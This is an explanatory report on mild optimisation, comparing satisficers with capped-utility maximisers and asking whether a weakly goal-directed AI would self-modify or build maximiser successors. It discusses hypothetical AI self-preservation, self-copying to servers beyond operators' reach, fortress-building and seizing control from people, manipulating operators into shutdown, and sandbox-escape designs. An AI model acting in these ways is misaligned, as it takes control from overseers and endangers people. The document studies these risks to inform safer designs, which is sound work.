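# Mild optimisation: would a weakly goal-directed AI turn itself into a strong optimiser, or build one?

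## What mild optimisation is, and why self-modification threatens it

Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, the usual example is a request to paint one car pink. A mild AI paints one car and stops. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, contrasts this with an AI that fills the galaxies with pink cars to get a better score. The entry lists more than a dozen other names for the idea, including "soft optimization", "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation", which suggests that nobody had defined it formally.

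Even a goal as limited as making one pink car could lead an AI to use all reachable matter. Suppose the AI gives a score of 1 to any outcome with at least one pink car and 0 to every other outcome, and always takes the plan with the highest expected score. A second pink car adds nothing to the score if the first is pink, but the AI can never be completely certain that it is. A camera may be faulty, or a record of the paint job may be wrong. The AI will therefore choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car over one with a 0.999 chance, however much more energy or paint the better plan needs, and it will prefer a 0.99999 chance to both. Another coat of paint, another camera or a spare car in a locked garage would each raise the probability slightly. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars would raise it further, the AI will rank that plan highest.

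So a modest goal does not by itself produce modest behaviour. The AI must also choose among plans in a modest way, and researchers have proposed several methods for this, such as accepting any plan that is good enough or drawing at random from the better ones. But an AI capable enough to need restraint may also be able to rewrite its own code or write another AI. If handing the job to an unrestrained optimiser is an easy way to get the car painted, a restrained AI might do that, and its own restraint would then do little to limit what happens.

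### Utility, thresholds and a word with two meanings

In decision theory, an agent is any system that picks actions for the sake of their outcomes. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and expected utility is the average of that number weighted by probability. For example, a plan with a 0.95 chance of a pink car (utility 1) and a 0.05 chance of none (utility 0) has an expected utility of 0.95. Verbs such as "prefer" and "approve" describe how an agent's decision rule ranks or admits options, and don't imply that it has feelings.

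A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. The AI that keeps making its success slightly more probable is a capped-utility maximiser, which means its utility stops rising at a set point, in this case one pink car. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, plans at 0.96 and 0.9999 are both acceptable, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

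The literature uses "satisficer" both for an agent that settles for a set level of *expected* utility and for one that settles for a set level of utility itself. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term only for the first and classes the second as a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit. His satisficer values every paperclip equally and has a target expected utility of 9, so it stops once it is 90% sure of having made ten (0.9 × 10 = 9). A capped-utility maximiser would keep counting the paperclips it already had, to become more certain of the total.

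Several readers of the post took the word in the capped sense anyway, and one of them distinguished the two agents with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. The expected yield is 10 paperclips, which clears the threshold of 9, so the satisficer accepts the gamble. A capped-utility maximiser with a cap of 9 counts no more than 9 paperclips in any outcome, so it values the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far less than simply making nine paperclips. The satisficer's measure is min(E[paperclips], 9) and the capped-utility maximiser's is E[min(paperclips, 9)], where E is the expected value.

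Arbital also uses "satisficing" in more than one sense. *Task (AI goal)* calls a capped scale a "satisficing utility function" and keeps "expected utility satisficer" for the agent with a threshold. *Task-directed AGI* applies "satisficing" to any order that takes only bounded effort. In this report, "satisficer" always means the agent with a threshold on expected utility.

### Low impact and limited tasks

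Mildness is also easy to confuse with low impact. *Low impact* describes an AI that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Such an AI could still pursue that aim to extremes. One example in the entry is an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged. Another spreads across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been had the AI done nothing. Both have a small impact by their own measure, but neither is mild. Mildness doesn't guarantee low impact either, because a plan that takes little effort to find can still have enormous effects, as pink paint made of self-replicating machines would.

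A limited task differs from mild optimisation because it limits the effort that the goal can call for, whereas mildness concerns the effort that the agent actually puts in. In Arbital's sense, a task is a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Suppose the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" is told to fill a cauldron before 1pm. If the broomstick is a capped-utility maximiser, the job has no natural end, because one more bucket always makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. If a probability of 0.95 is enough, the job is finite, because some plan reaches that threshold and there is no endless series of more laborious plans that count as better. But flooding the whole workshop also reaches 0.95, and the threshold doesn't exclude it.

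A designer would want an AI to have a small and clearly achievable goal, a penalty on impact and a mild way of optimising. The guess on Arbital is that an AI with all three might "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

### Successors, and the goals that judge them

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own goals, decision rule or abilities. A successor is any agent or optimising process that an agent builds or turns itself into, whether it replaces the original or runs beside it as a helper. The term covers both cases because a mild AI could create a strong optimiser either by deleting its own restraint or by keeping it and writing a second program that has none.

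A successor does not have to be a complete agent. Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces one part of its surroundings towards a particular temperature, and that inside a planning program, a step that picks the highest-ranking candidate is often as easy to add as one that picks a random good candidate. Strong optimisation could therefore enter through small components. An AI might also build a strong optimiser to save itself effort, just as a sufficiently clever person who wanted to avoid work might at some point build an AI to do it. The most powerful successor is therefore not necessarily the one that takes the most effort to make.

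An agent uses its current goals to judge a possible successor. If the pink-car AI were offered a rewrite that would give it the goal of painting cars blue, it would turn the offer down. After the rewrite, it would count a blue car as a success. But it has to decide before the rewrite, while it still has its old goal, and by that goal a world with a blue car and no pink one scores 0. This is why arguments about advanced AI usually assume that an agent will protect its goals.

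Suppose instead that the rewrite keeps the goal of a pink car and removes only the restraint. The AI's current utility function gives it no reason to object to this successor, and if the successor is more likely to get the car painted, it scores higher than the AI would by staying as it is. In many mild designs, the restraint is part of the decision rule and the utility function covers only the car, so the agent's reasons for protecting its utility function don't apply to its restraint. Whether the restraint survives depends on how the decision rule handles the choice of a successor.

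### Why capable systems might move towards maximising

The classic argument that AI systems will tend to become stronger optimisers comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, sets out the steps. A system that improves its own algorithms performs better for the whole of its future, so self-improvement serves almost any goal. A mistake that altered the goal would last just as long (an agent that loves books might become one that burns them), so the system has reason to make its goals explicit before modifying itself. If it has several goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, it needs a way to weigh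 them against each other, such as a utility function. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, to show that any agent that does not act as though it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Economic competition and natural selection remove only the flaws that some rival is already exploiting, but a system that can redesign itself has reason to find and repair every flaw, until it becomes a maximiser. Omohundro also doubted that a ban on self-modification would help, since a system that could not change its own code might build a proxy agent to run the changed code instead.

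Armstrong, in *AI prediction case study 5*, splits the thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. He finds the weak claim well supported and thinks the strong one needs extra assumptions. The theorem identifies a disadvantage of not being a maximiser, but it doesn't show that every agent will try to become one. An agent that loses only small amounts to exploiters may accept the loss. An agent with a poor grasp of its own values may also judge the change too dangerous, because a maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. These are good objections, but they apply mainly to agents that start out without a clear utility function. A mild agent with a definite goal, such as getting cars painted, might still build a maximiser simply because maximisers are good at achieving such goals.

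*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The aims he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to file them. Seen this way, the aims are reasons for action, and other reasons can outweigh them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent may even change its final goals, for instance to make a promise to others credible or to free the storage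 used by a part of its utility function that it will probably never need. Bostrom sees the strongest case for cognitive enhancement in an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, which doesn't describe an AI with one car to paint. But he also argues that a narrow goal does little to prevent expansion when resources are easy to obtain. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos for computers and defences, and if expansion took almost no effort, a marginal benefit would be enough to justify it. A maximiser would take every such benefit but a mild agent might not, so Bostrom's reasons don't settle what a mild agent would do unless we also know its decision rule.

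### Permit, prefer or forbid

Alignment researchers call a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent using it approves of building successors that use the same rule, and reflectively stable if the agent approves *only* of such successors. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the satisficer as an example of consistency, since building a second satisficer can be an acceptable way to reach the threshold. The satisficer is not stable, because building a maximiser may also be acceptable. The entry's example of stability is an agent that values only paperclips and maximises their number, since it will build only other paperclip maximisers.

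In a mild design, the mildness itself needs to be stable. An agent can be stable in one respect but not another, like the AI that keeps its goal of having one pink car but discards its restraint. Stability also isn't good in itself, since a paperclip maximiser that remains one is bad for everyone else.

The two terms blur the distinction between accepting an option and ranking it above the alternatives. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, denies that satisficers are reflectively consistent, because in some situations they would prefer to become maximisers. Arbital calls them consistent because they would accept another satisficer. Both can be right about the behaviour, since a satisficer could accept another satisficer and still prefer to become a maximiser. A more useful test for any mild agent is whether its decision rule permits, prefers or forbids building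 or becoming a maximiser. The rule permits this step if both the step and some alternative are acceptable, prefers it if it ranks above every alternative, and forbids it if it is excluded however well it would serve the goal.

Suppose an AI has three ways to get a car painted pink. The table shows how differently three decision rules treat each one. Utility is again 1 for a pink car and 0 otherwise, so each option's expected utility equals its chance of success.

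| Option | Chance of a pink car | Capped-utility maximiser | Satisficer with threshold 0.95 | Capped-utility maximiser with a ban on building optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car once | 0.96 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Paint it, inspect it, touch it up | 0.98 | Rejects | Accepts | Chooses |
| Build a maximiser and give it the job | 0.9999 | Chooses | Accepts | Excludes |

The capped-utility maximiser prefers to build a maximiser because that option scores highest, at 0.9999. The satisficer may build one too, since all three options clear its threshold. Its rule doesn't choose among them, so something else must, perhaps the order in which a search finds them. If the satisficer picks at random, it builds a maximiser one time in three. The ban forbids building one, so an agent under it settles for 0.98.

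These verdicts depend on the options and the numbers as well as on the rule. Raising the satisficer's threshold to 0.99 makes building a maximiser the only acceptable option on the list, so an agent that was permitted to build one now has to. The ban works in the table only because the example stipulates that it does. A real ban would need a way to recognise every kind of successor, including the proxy agents that Omohundro expected and the small maximising steps inside a planning program. It could still permit some successors, since Arbital allows that a mild AI might still count as mild if it builds a second AI that optimises no harder than the first.

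## An agent with a small goal or a faint aversion

The pink-car AI could reach its goal in an afternoon, but as a capped-utility maximiser it would build a maximiser rather than accept a 0.98 chance of success. Having an easy goal doesn't prevent this, because the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, and it cares about nothing else that would compete with making sure.

### Why the work never ends

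Arbital gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use up all the energy in the universe. The condition is that for any plan, whatever its spread of possible outcomes, there is another plan that the agent ranks higher and that needs one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule). No plan that leaves energy unspent can then be the agent's favourite.

The condition concerns only the ranking of the plans, so the gains can be tiny and can keep shrinking. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that the car isn't pink, and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first inspection lowers the risk to 0.0001 and the second to 0.00001. The total gain stays below 0.001 however many inspections the AI makes, but one more inspection is always better than stopping.

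Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a version of the argument with paperclips and uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a summary for a reading group on the book, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are really ten than by doing nothing. Even if it values another test only slightly, it will run one if it has nothing better to do.

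The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson call this behaviour entrenchment in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), and trace it to three assumptions: the AI maximises expected utility; it is "regular", meaning that it assigns a positive probability to anything that could happen; and its utility depends only on whether it at least reaches its goal, so overshooting doesn't reduce it. In their example, an AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips makes a million to be safe. It becomes 99.999% confident that it has reached the goal, but continues until it is competing with humanity for resources.

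If the goal is *exactly* a thousand paperclips, making spare ones lowers the chance of success, but the AI can still count and recount. Goldstein and Robinson allow that with some goals an AI might reach an equilibrium, where no available action would raise the probability of success. Arbital's condition would then fail, perhaps because another camera would add more ways for things to go wrong than it removed. The AI would stop there, though it might already have used far more than one car's worth of resources.

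### Building a fortress

Rechecking mostly wastes resources, but protecting the car can bring the AI into conflict with people. Suppose the car has to stay pink for good, and the AI puts the remaining risk of failure at 0.001. Of this, 0.0006 comes from people, who might repaint the car, scrap it, or switch off the AI while the car still needs looking after. Another 0.0003 comes from rust, fire and accidents, and 0.0001 from the chance that the AI has the colour wrong. These figures are invented, but with any similar set the AI gains more from controlling people than from making sure of the colour, even if it has no hostility towards them. Guards at the garage, spare pink cars in other cities, backup copies of the AI, and the land and power stations to support all this would each raise the probability of success a little.

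Some of these defences would be successor AIs. A guard that can outwit every possible car thief is itself a strong optimiser, and the pink-car AI has no reason to build restraint into it if that would make it a worse guard. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argued that an agent can often get what it wants simply and effectively by building a maximising helper to gather resources. Even if the agent stops once it is satisfied, the helper may carry on unsupervised.

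### How faint is a faint preference?

An AI that cares only slightly about the car, but about nothing else, would go to just as much trouble as one that cares a lot. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes every expected utility in the same proportion, so the AI's choices stay the same. For example, if the utility of a pink car is multiplied by 0.01, a plan with a 0.999 chance of success is worth 0.00999 and one with a 0.99999 chance is worth 0.0099999, so the AI still prefers the second.

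A preference can be faint only in comparison with something else that the same agent cares about. Suppose the AI's main job is to run a warehouse for a year. A perfect year of warehouse work is worth 1, and a pink car at the end of it is worth a further *w* = 0.01. Some measure would raise the probability of a pink car by Δp, at a cost of *c* in lost warehouse work. The AI takes the measure when

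*w* × Δp > *c*

If the measure raises the probability from 0.999 to 0.99999, then Δp is 0.00099 and *w* × Δp is 0.0000099. The AI will take any such measure that reduces the value of the warehouse work by less than 0.0000099. If that value builds up evenly over the year, this is a little over five minutes' work.

A person couldn't build much of a fortress in five minutes, so a faint preference does protect people when the AI has human-level ability. But the inequality only limits how much effort the AI will put into a measure, and a more capable AI can do more with the same effort. Suppose the AI could copy itself onto servers that its operators can't reach, so that it can go on protecting the car. The table shows how strongly it would have to care about the car for this to be worthwhile, depending on how long the copying takes.

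| Time the measure takes | Cost *c*, as a share of the year's work | Smallest weight *w* at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.00114 | 1.15 |
| 1 hour | 0.000114 | 0.115 |
| 10 minutes | 0.0000190 | 0.0192 |
| 1 minute | 0.0000019 | 0.0019 |

An AI that needs ten hours would have to care more about the car than about the whole year's work, but one that needs one minute would do it even if it cared only a fifth as much as the warehouse AI does. If designers make an aversion ten times fainter, the benefit disappears once the AI can do the same thing ten times faster.

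How likely the threat is also matters. If the car has a 0.5 chance of surviving the year and guards would raise this to 0.99, then *w* × Δp is 0.0049, or about 43 hours of work. An AI with a faint aversion can therefore do a lot of work to prevent an outcome it expects.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain aims because those aims would raise their chances of success. David Thorstad suggests in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that there may be reason to treat the two claims separately. The inequality shows why, since an aim raises the chance of success whenever Δp is positive, but an agent will pursue it only if *w* × Δp also exceeds *c*.

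Greater ability reduces the part of *c* that comes from effort or the risk of failure, but not the part that comes from harm the agent itself cares about. If the warehouse AI gave real weight to people keeping control of their own affairs, it would object to taking that control away just as much however easily it could do so. Adding more small goals wouldn't restrain it in this way. An AI that wanted a pink car, a watered plant and a tidy shelf would soon have all three, and protecting them would then be the only use it had for its abilities.

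### Charges, deadlines and opposition

A designer could give the AI a competing reason to conserve resources by lowering its utility as it uses them. In the original case, where the car is worth 1 and the remaining risk is 0.001, suppose each kilowatt-hour used lowers the AI's utility by 0.000001. Removing the whole risk is worth 0.001, so the AI will never use more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours on it. A stronger AI gets more out of each kilowatt-hour but has the same limit.

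The energy penalty competes with the AI's goal, contrary to the assumption that nothing does, and it can restrain even an AI that no one could defeat. But it has to be part of the utility function, because if energy is just hard to obtain now, the restraint will weaken as the AI gets better at obtaining it. The penalty also has to count the energy that the AI's helpers use. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested combining limits on computing cycles, space and energy with a tolerance for being only 89% to 95% certain, but added that Bostrom had considered similar ideas and still thought it extremely difficult to constrain an AI. Penalties on effort and impact face the same difficulties in a more general form.

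If an AI's goal is for the car to be pink at noon on Friday, guarding it that afternoon adds nothing. Goldstein and Robinson think that goals with a date attached may be particularly immune to entrenchment, although an AI that is unsure of the time might carry on after noon in case its clock is fast. An AI told to paint the car "as soon as possible" has no such cutoff. It would paint quickly and could then spend forever making sure the car was pink, because if it found a mistake, a late pink car would still be better than none.

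A deadline is less effective against a much stronger AI, because it limits how long the AI works but not how much it can do in that time. An AI that could take over a city in an hour could do it on Friday morning. The AI also has no reason to dismantle its guards at noon, since nothing they do afterwards affects its score.

The fortress argument assumes that every defence raises the probability of success, but seizing resources might provoke people into stopping the AI, which could then lose the car. Suppose the AI's chance of success is 0.999 if it keeps the peace, 0.99999 if it fights and wins, and 0 if it fights and loses. Fighting is better only if its chance of winning is above 0.999 ÷ 0.99999, or about 0.99901. With such a small goal, the AI has so little to gain that it has to be almost sure of winning. By contrast, an AI that valued every pink car equally, and could have one car in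 peace or a billion after a victory, would fight if its chance of winning were better than one in a billion.

A much stronger AI *would* be almost sure of winning. With a 0.9999 chance of victory, fighting gives it about 0.99989, which is more than 0.999. *Superintelligence* argues more generally that legal and economic sanctions depend on a balance of power, and can't restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

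Bostrom also describes a reward scheme with a capped utility function. The AI's designers give it a final goal of receiving certain secret strings of numbers, which they hand over at a steady rate while it cooperates and destroy if it tries to take them. The first string provides 99% of all the utility the AI could ever have, the second provides 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose the AI runs a 1% risk of losing the first string if it cooperates and a 2% risk if it rebels. The expected utility of that string is then 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 if it cooperates and 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 if it rebels. All the later strings together can add only 0.01, so the AI has little reason to gamble on a long-term plan.

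By the same arithmetic, rebellion can be the better choice. The operators might change their minds, raise the standard, fail to notice good work or become incapacitated. If these risks add up to 3% and the AI could seize control with a 1% risk of failure, cooperation is worth 0.9603 and seizure 0.9801. Bostrom thinks seizing control might be very easy for an AI that was never confined. Proposals to keep language models satisfied using few resources depend on a similar comparison.

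He does describe one deterrent that could work on an AI that nobody can defeat. The AI might suspect that it is living in a computer simulation whose makers reward cooperation. If it values every paperclip equally, it can largely ignore this possibility, since a simulation offers it little influence over the number of paperclips. An AI with a small goal can't ignore it, because a simulation could give it everything it wants. Suppose the one-car AI gives a probability of 0.001 to being in a simulation where it would lose the car by seizing control. Even if it were certain to win in the real world, fighting would be worth only 0.999 × 0.99999, or about 0.99899, which is just below the 0.999 it gets by keeping the peace. But this depends on the AI's guess about what a simulation's makers would reward. The AI's designers have little control over that guess, and an AI that suspected the makers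 of rewarding boldness would reach the opposite conclusion.

An agent with a small goal might also ask for what it wants. Another reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world, since this would arouse opposition, and make very modest demands instead. People might grant them, and so might a more powerful AI that wanted to placate possible opponents. The suggestion applies to a capped-utility maximiser too, because asking gives the AI an easy, peaceful option. If people's promise never to touch the car raises its chances from 0.999 to 0.9999, using force to reach 0.99999 would add only 0.00009, which is worth less than half a minute's work to the warehouse AI.

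But an AI that cares only about the car will still want to take the last 0.00009 if it can do so safely, and a very strong AI may trust its own guards more than a human promise. A concession will satisfy such an AI only if conquest would make it lose something else it cares about.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose using an easy goal by building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get such an AI to work, its designers put obstacles between it and the off switch and remove them once it has completed a task. They might keep the switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An AI that can't break the lock has to complete the task to reach the switch. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so its designers find out about a dangerous ability without being harmed by it.

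The goal of shutting down also seems to escape the argument from residual uncertainty. An AI can keep doubting whether it has really made a thousand paperclips, but it can't do anything once it has shut down. While it is running, it also can't mistakenly believe that it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson support this with Descartes' argument that any thinking thing can be certain it exists. They conclude that any entrenchment would have to come before the AI successfully shuts down.

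A shutdown-seeking AI that feared it would get only one attempt might disempower humanity first and press the button afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might block the AI if it tried this, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown is more reliable. They add that people who noticed what it was doing could simply let it shut down. The first answer depends on the AI having a fair chance of losing, as in the comparison between keeping the peace and fighting. The second is more robust because people can grant shutdown at once without giving up much. If they do, even a very strong AI gains nothing from conquest, unless it is worried about what happens after it is off.

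An AI that wants to be shut down could also force people to switch it off. When Goldstein and Robinson's draft appeared online, several readers pointed out that such an AI, if given a hard task, might find it easier to do something terrible so that people would shut it down. One reader compared this with an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 for a staples factory. The staples AI doesn't want to be switched off, so it has a reason to hold back. A shutdown-seeking AI doesn't have that reason, because people give it what it wants when they switch it off.

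According to the draft, successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the AI would merely shut down. The published paper takes the worry more seriously and proposes designing the AI's surroundings so that misbehaving works less well than doing the task. One suggestion is a "slow shutdown", in which people cut a misbehaving AI's computing power until it is barely running and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. This could work while people control the AI's computing power, but a much stronger AI might take that control from them.

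The hardest cases concern what happens after shutdown. One reader of the draft thought that an AI seeking permanent shutdown might permanently disempower humanity before switching itself off, to remove the small chance of someone reviving it. Another imagined it starting a nuclear war so that nobody was left to repair it or supply power. Both scenarios assume that the AI wants to stay off, since an AI that only wanted to be off once would lose nothing if it were later restarted.

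Goldstein and Robinson also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown, but they see more danger in temporary shutdown. An AI that expected to be switched back on might set up cyber defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off, especially if it had a second goal such as making paperclips. They think an AI that wanted permanent shutdown might have less reason to entrench itself. That seems right if the only threat is being destroyed, but it overlooks the risk that someone revives the AI. They do warn that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy a large part of the population along with itself, and that an AI that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they all stay off.

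An AI that has shut down can't guard its own off switch, so it would have to leave something behind to guard it. Goldstein and Robinson mainly discuss successors built to help with work. An AI that has to make paperclips to earn its shutdown might build specialised AIs to help, and these might not seek shutdown themselves. They reply that an AI designer would face the same problems as a human one. Its creation might learn the wrong goal, and shutdown is a general way to make an AI safe, so the designer would probably build helpers that also seek shutdown.

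The writer Gwern objected in the online discussion that a suicidal model might well produce non-suicidal versions of itself, perhaps as a means to its own shutdown. When the authors gave the same reply, Gwern answered that the goal of shutting oneself down does not cover other AIs. Another reader described an AI that builds a research assistant and controls it without giving it safe goals. The assistant starts trying to escape only after people have checked it, found it useful and let the first AI shut down.

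The paper's reply is somewhat convincing for a helper that could ruin its maker's chances of being shut down, but much less so for a helper whose job is to keep its maker off. A guard that wanted its own shutdown would stop guarding at the first opportunity, so the maker does better with a guard that wants to keep running. An AI that wants to stay off therefore prefers to leave a lasting guard, if this makes a restart less likely and doesn't endanger the shutdown. If the AI only wants to be off once, its rule permits such a guard but gives it no reason to build one.

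The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) starts from worries of this kind in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. His design gives an AI a primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of being helpful if it can't shut down. Such an AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first release other powerful AIs to make sure that its shutdown had worked, or delay while it rearranged the world in favour of its plan and backup plans. Conitzer would have the goal specify a quick, graceful shutdown, and define it as pressing the button and *thereby* shutting down. An AI that cared only about the button might press it and keep running, while one that cared only about shutdown might use another method, such as a bomb.

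He also puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and the outside world. The inner one is just strong enough that an escape from it would be worrying. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits between it and the outer sandbox, which is as hard to escape as possible. Any dangerous ability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if the concern is unrestricted web access, a single visit to a certain public website could open the inner sandbox. The AI could then reach its goal much more easily than by conquest or by building other AIs.

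Conitzer sketches a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI, and lists "spin off additional AIs in the world" among the dangerous abilities. The proof assumes that for every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox. It also assumes that developers will test an AI somewhere between those two levels before they try anything stronger, that this AI will immediately break out and press the button, and that the developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

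Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and offers the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the method foolproof. The third already assumes that the AI doesn't pause to build a guard. The proof shows only that the keepers would never build an AI stronger than themselves, provided they stop after the first shutdown. It offers no defence against an AI that is already stronger. Conitzer worries that after a shutdown the keepers might keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get the AI back to work.

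## An agent that accepts anything good enough

Unlike a capped-utility maximiser, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has no reason to add guards, spare cars or extra cameras once it has painted the car and puts the chance of success at 0.96. Armstrong acknowledges this attraction in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, but argues that a satisficer able to improve itself can reach its threshold very easily by turning itself into a maximiser.

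### Armstrong's argument

The argument starts by comparing two worlds. Each contains an agent with the same utility function U, such as the number of paperclips, but in one world the agent maximises U and in the other it satisfices. Armstrong claims that expected utility is at least as high in the first world:

E[U in the maximiser's world] ≥ E[U in the satisficer's world]

A maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility at every decision, while a satisficer sometimes takes one with lower expected utility.

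Suppose a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold. It could instead turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser work out how to reach it. If rewriting itself is simple, as Armstrong expects for a self-improving AI, this is the easier way to reach the threshold. He concludes that we should assume "satisficers are as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers" unless designers can write very reliable criteria that ban every variant of this technique.

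The inequality holds if the two agents differ only in their decision rules. Armstrong told a reader that he was comparing the maximiser with an "otherwise equivalent" satisficer, and he made an exception for worlds where other agents penalise maximisers. For example, if people switched off every maximiser they discovered, a maximiser might make fewer paperclips than a satisficer.

But a satisficer compares each expected utility only with its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 9 paperclips, and the agent expects 11 if it stays as it is and 15 if it becomes a maximiser. The inequality holds, but both options meet the threshold, so the agent may rewrite itself but has no reason to prefer doing so. If it expected only 8 paperclips from staying as it is, only the rewrite would be acceptable. So the inequality gives a satisficer a reason to change only when it would otherwise fall short of its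 threshold.

For a satisficer that is already over its threshold, the argument therefore rests on the claim that rewriting is easy. It may well be, since the change could be as small as replacing "take the first option that reaches 9" with "take the best option". However, the threshold doesn't rank acceptable options by effort either, so ease matters only if something else in the agent favours easy options, such as a search that looks at simple plans first. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* observed that a satisficer's choice depends on the order in which options come up, and that Armstrong's conclusion might still follow if the easier ones come first. The maximiser would still have to carry out some strategy, so rewriting saves only the planning and is most tempting when a good plan is hard to find.

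A ban on self-modification wouldn't solve the problem, for the reason Omohundro gave. A reader who made the same point about satisficers added that a satisficer might build a self-replicating paperclip machine, which would be nowhere near a maximiser but still extremely dangerous. A satisficer can therefore do great harm without taking the step Armstrong describes.

### A game show with a target of nine

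One reader asked why a satisficer that would do best by acting like a maximiser couldn't just act like one without rewriting itself. A commenter, BruceyB, answered with an example that *Satisficers want to become maximisers* now cites. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10.

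Sally knows that she would accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected utility as a satisficer is therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would turn down the 9 and take the 10, which gives

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Staying a satisficer misses the target and becoming a maximiser meets it, so Sally rewrites herself.

The target is an average over both results of the toss, so Sally has to get more than 9 when she wins to make up for getting only 8 when she loses. But once she has won, 9 paperclips are good enough, and she has no reason to hold out for more. Choosing at random between two acceptable prizes wouldn't be enough, because if she turned down the first with probability *p*, her expected utility would be 8.5 + *p*/2, which reaches 9 only if she is certain to turn it down.

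Whether Sally needs to rewrite herself depends on the target:

| Target | What she takes if she wins | Expected utility as a satisficer | Expected utility as a maximiser | Rewriting herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Acceptable, but not needed |
| Above 8.5, up to 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | The only way to meet the target |
| Above 9, up to 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Makes no difference |

If Sally's target is above 9, she already turns down the first prize and does as well as a maximiser, although neither of them meets the target before the toss. She has to change only if her target falls within a narrow range.

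BruceyB called the example contrived, but similar situations could arise in ordinary work. Suppose the pink-car AI has a threshold of 0.95. There is a 0.05 chance that its paint doesn't arrive, in which case its chance of success is 0.5. If the paint does arrive, the AI can do a quick job with a 0.95 chance of success or a careful one with a 0.99 chance. If it will settle for the quick job, its overall chance is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9275, which is below the threshold. If it will do the careful job, its overall chance is 0.9655, so before the delivery it has a reason to make sure it won't settle for the quick job later.

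In both examples, the agent has to change something, but it doesn't have to become a maximiser. Sally could raise her target to 10, or add a single rule to refuse the first prize. If she became a maximiser, though, she wouldn't need to work out in advance which of her later choices will matter. That makes becoming one more attractive in a long, unpredictable task than in a game with one decision.

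Another reader objected that the example confuses two kinds of agent, neither of which would need to change. A real satisficer would value the game at 9 from the start and be content, while a capped-utility maximiser with a cap of 9 would see no difference between 9 paperclips and 10. The objection is right about the capped-utility maximiser, for which the game is worth 8.5 whichever prize it plans to take. But the game is worth 9 to a satisficer only if she can rely on herself to refuse the first prize, and Sally's rule doesn't require her to refuse it.

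Sally could rely on herself if she chose a policy for every situation she might face and then kept to it whatever she learned. Some readers noted that an agent using updateless decision theory already works like this. She would then have two policies to compare, "take the first prize" at 8.5 and "refuse it" at 9. Only the second meets her target, so she would refuse the 9 paperclips without rewriting anything.

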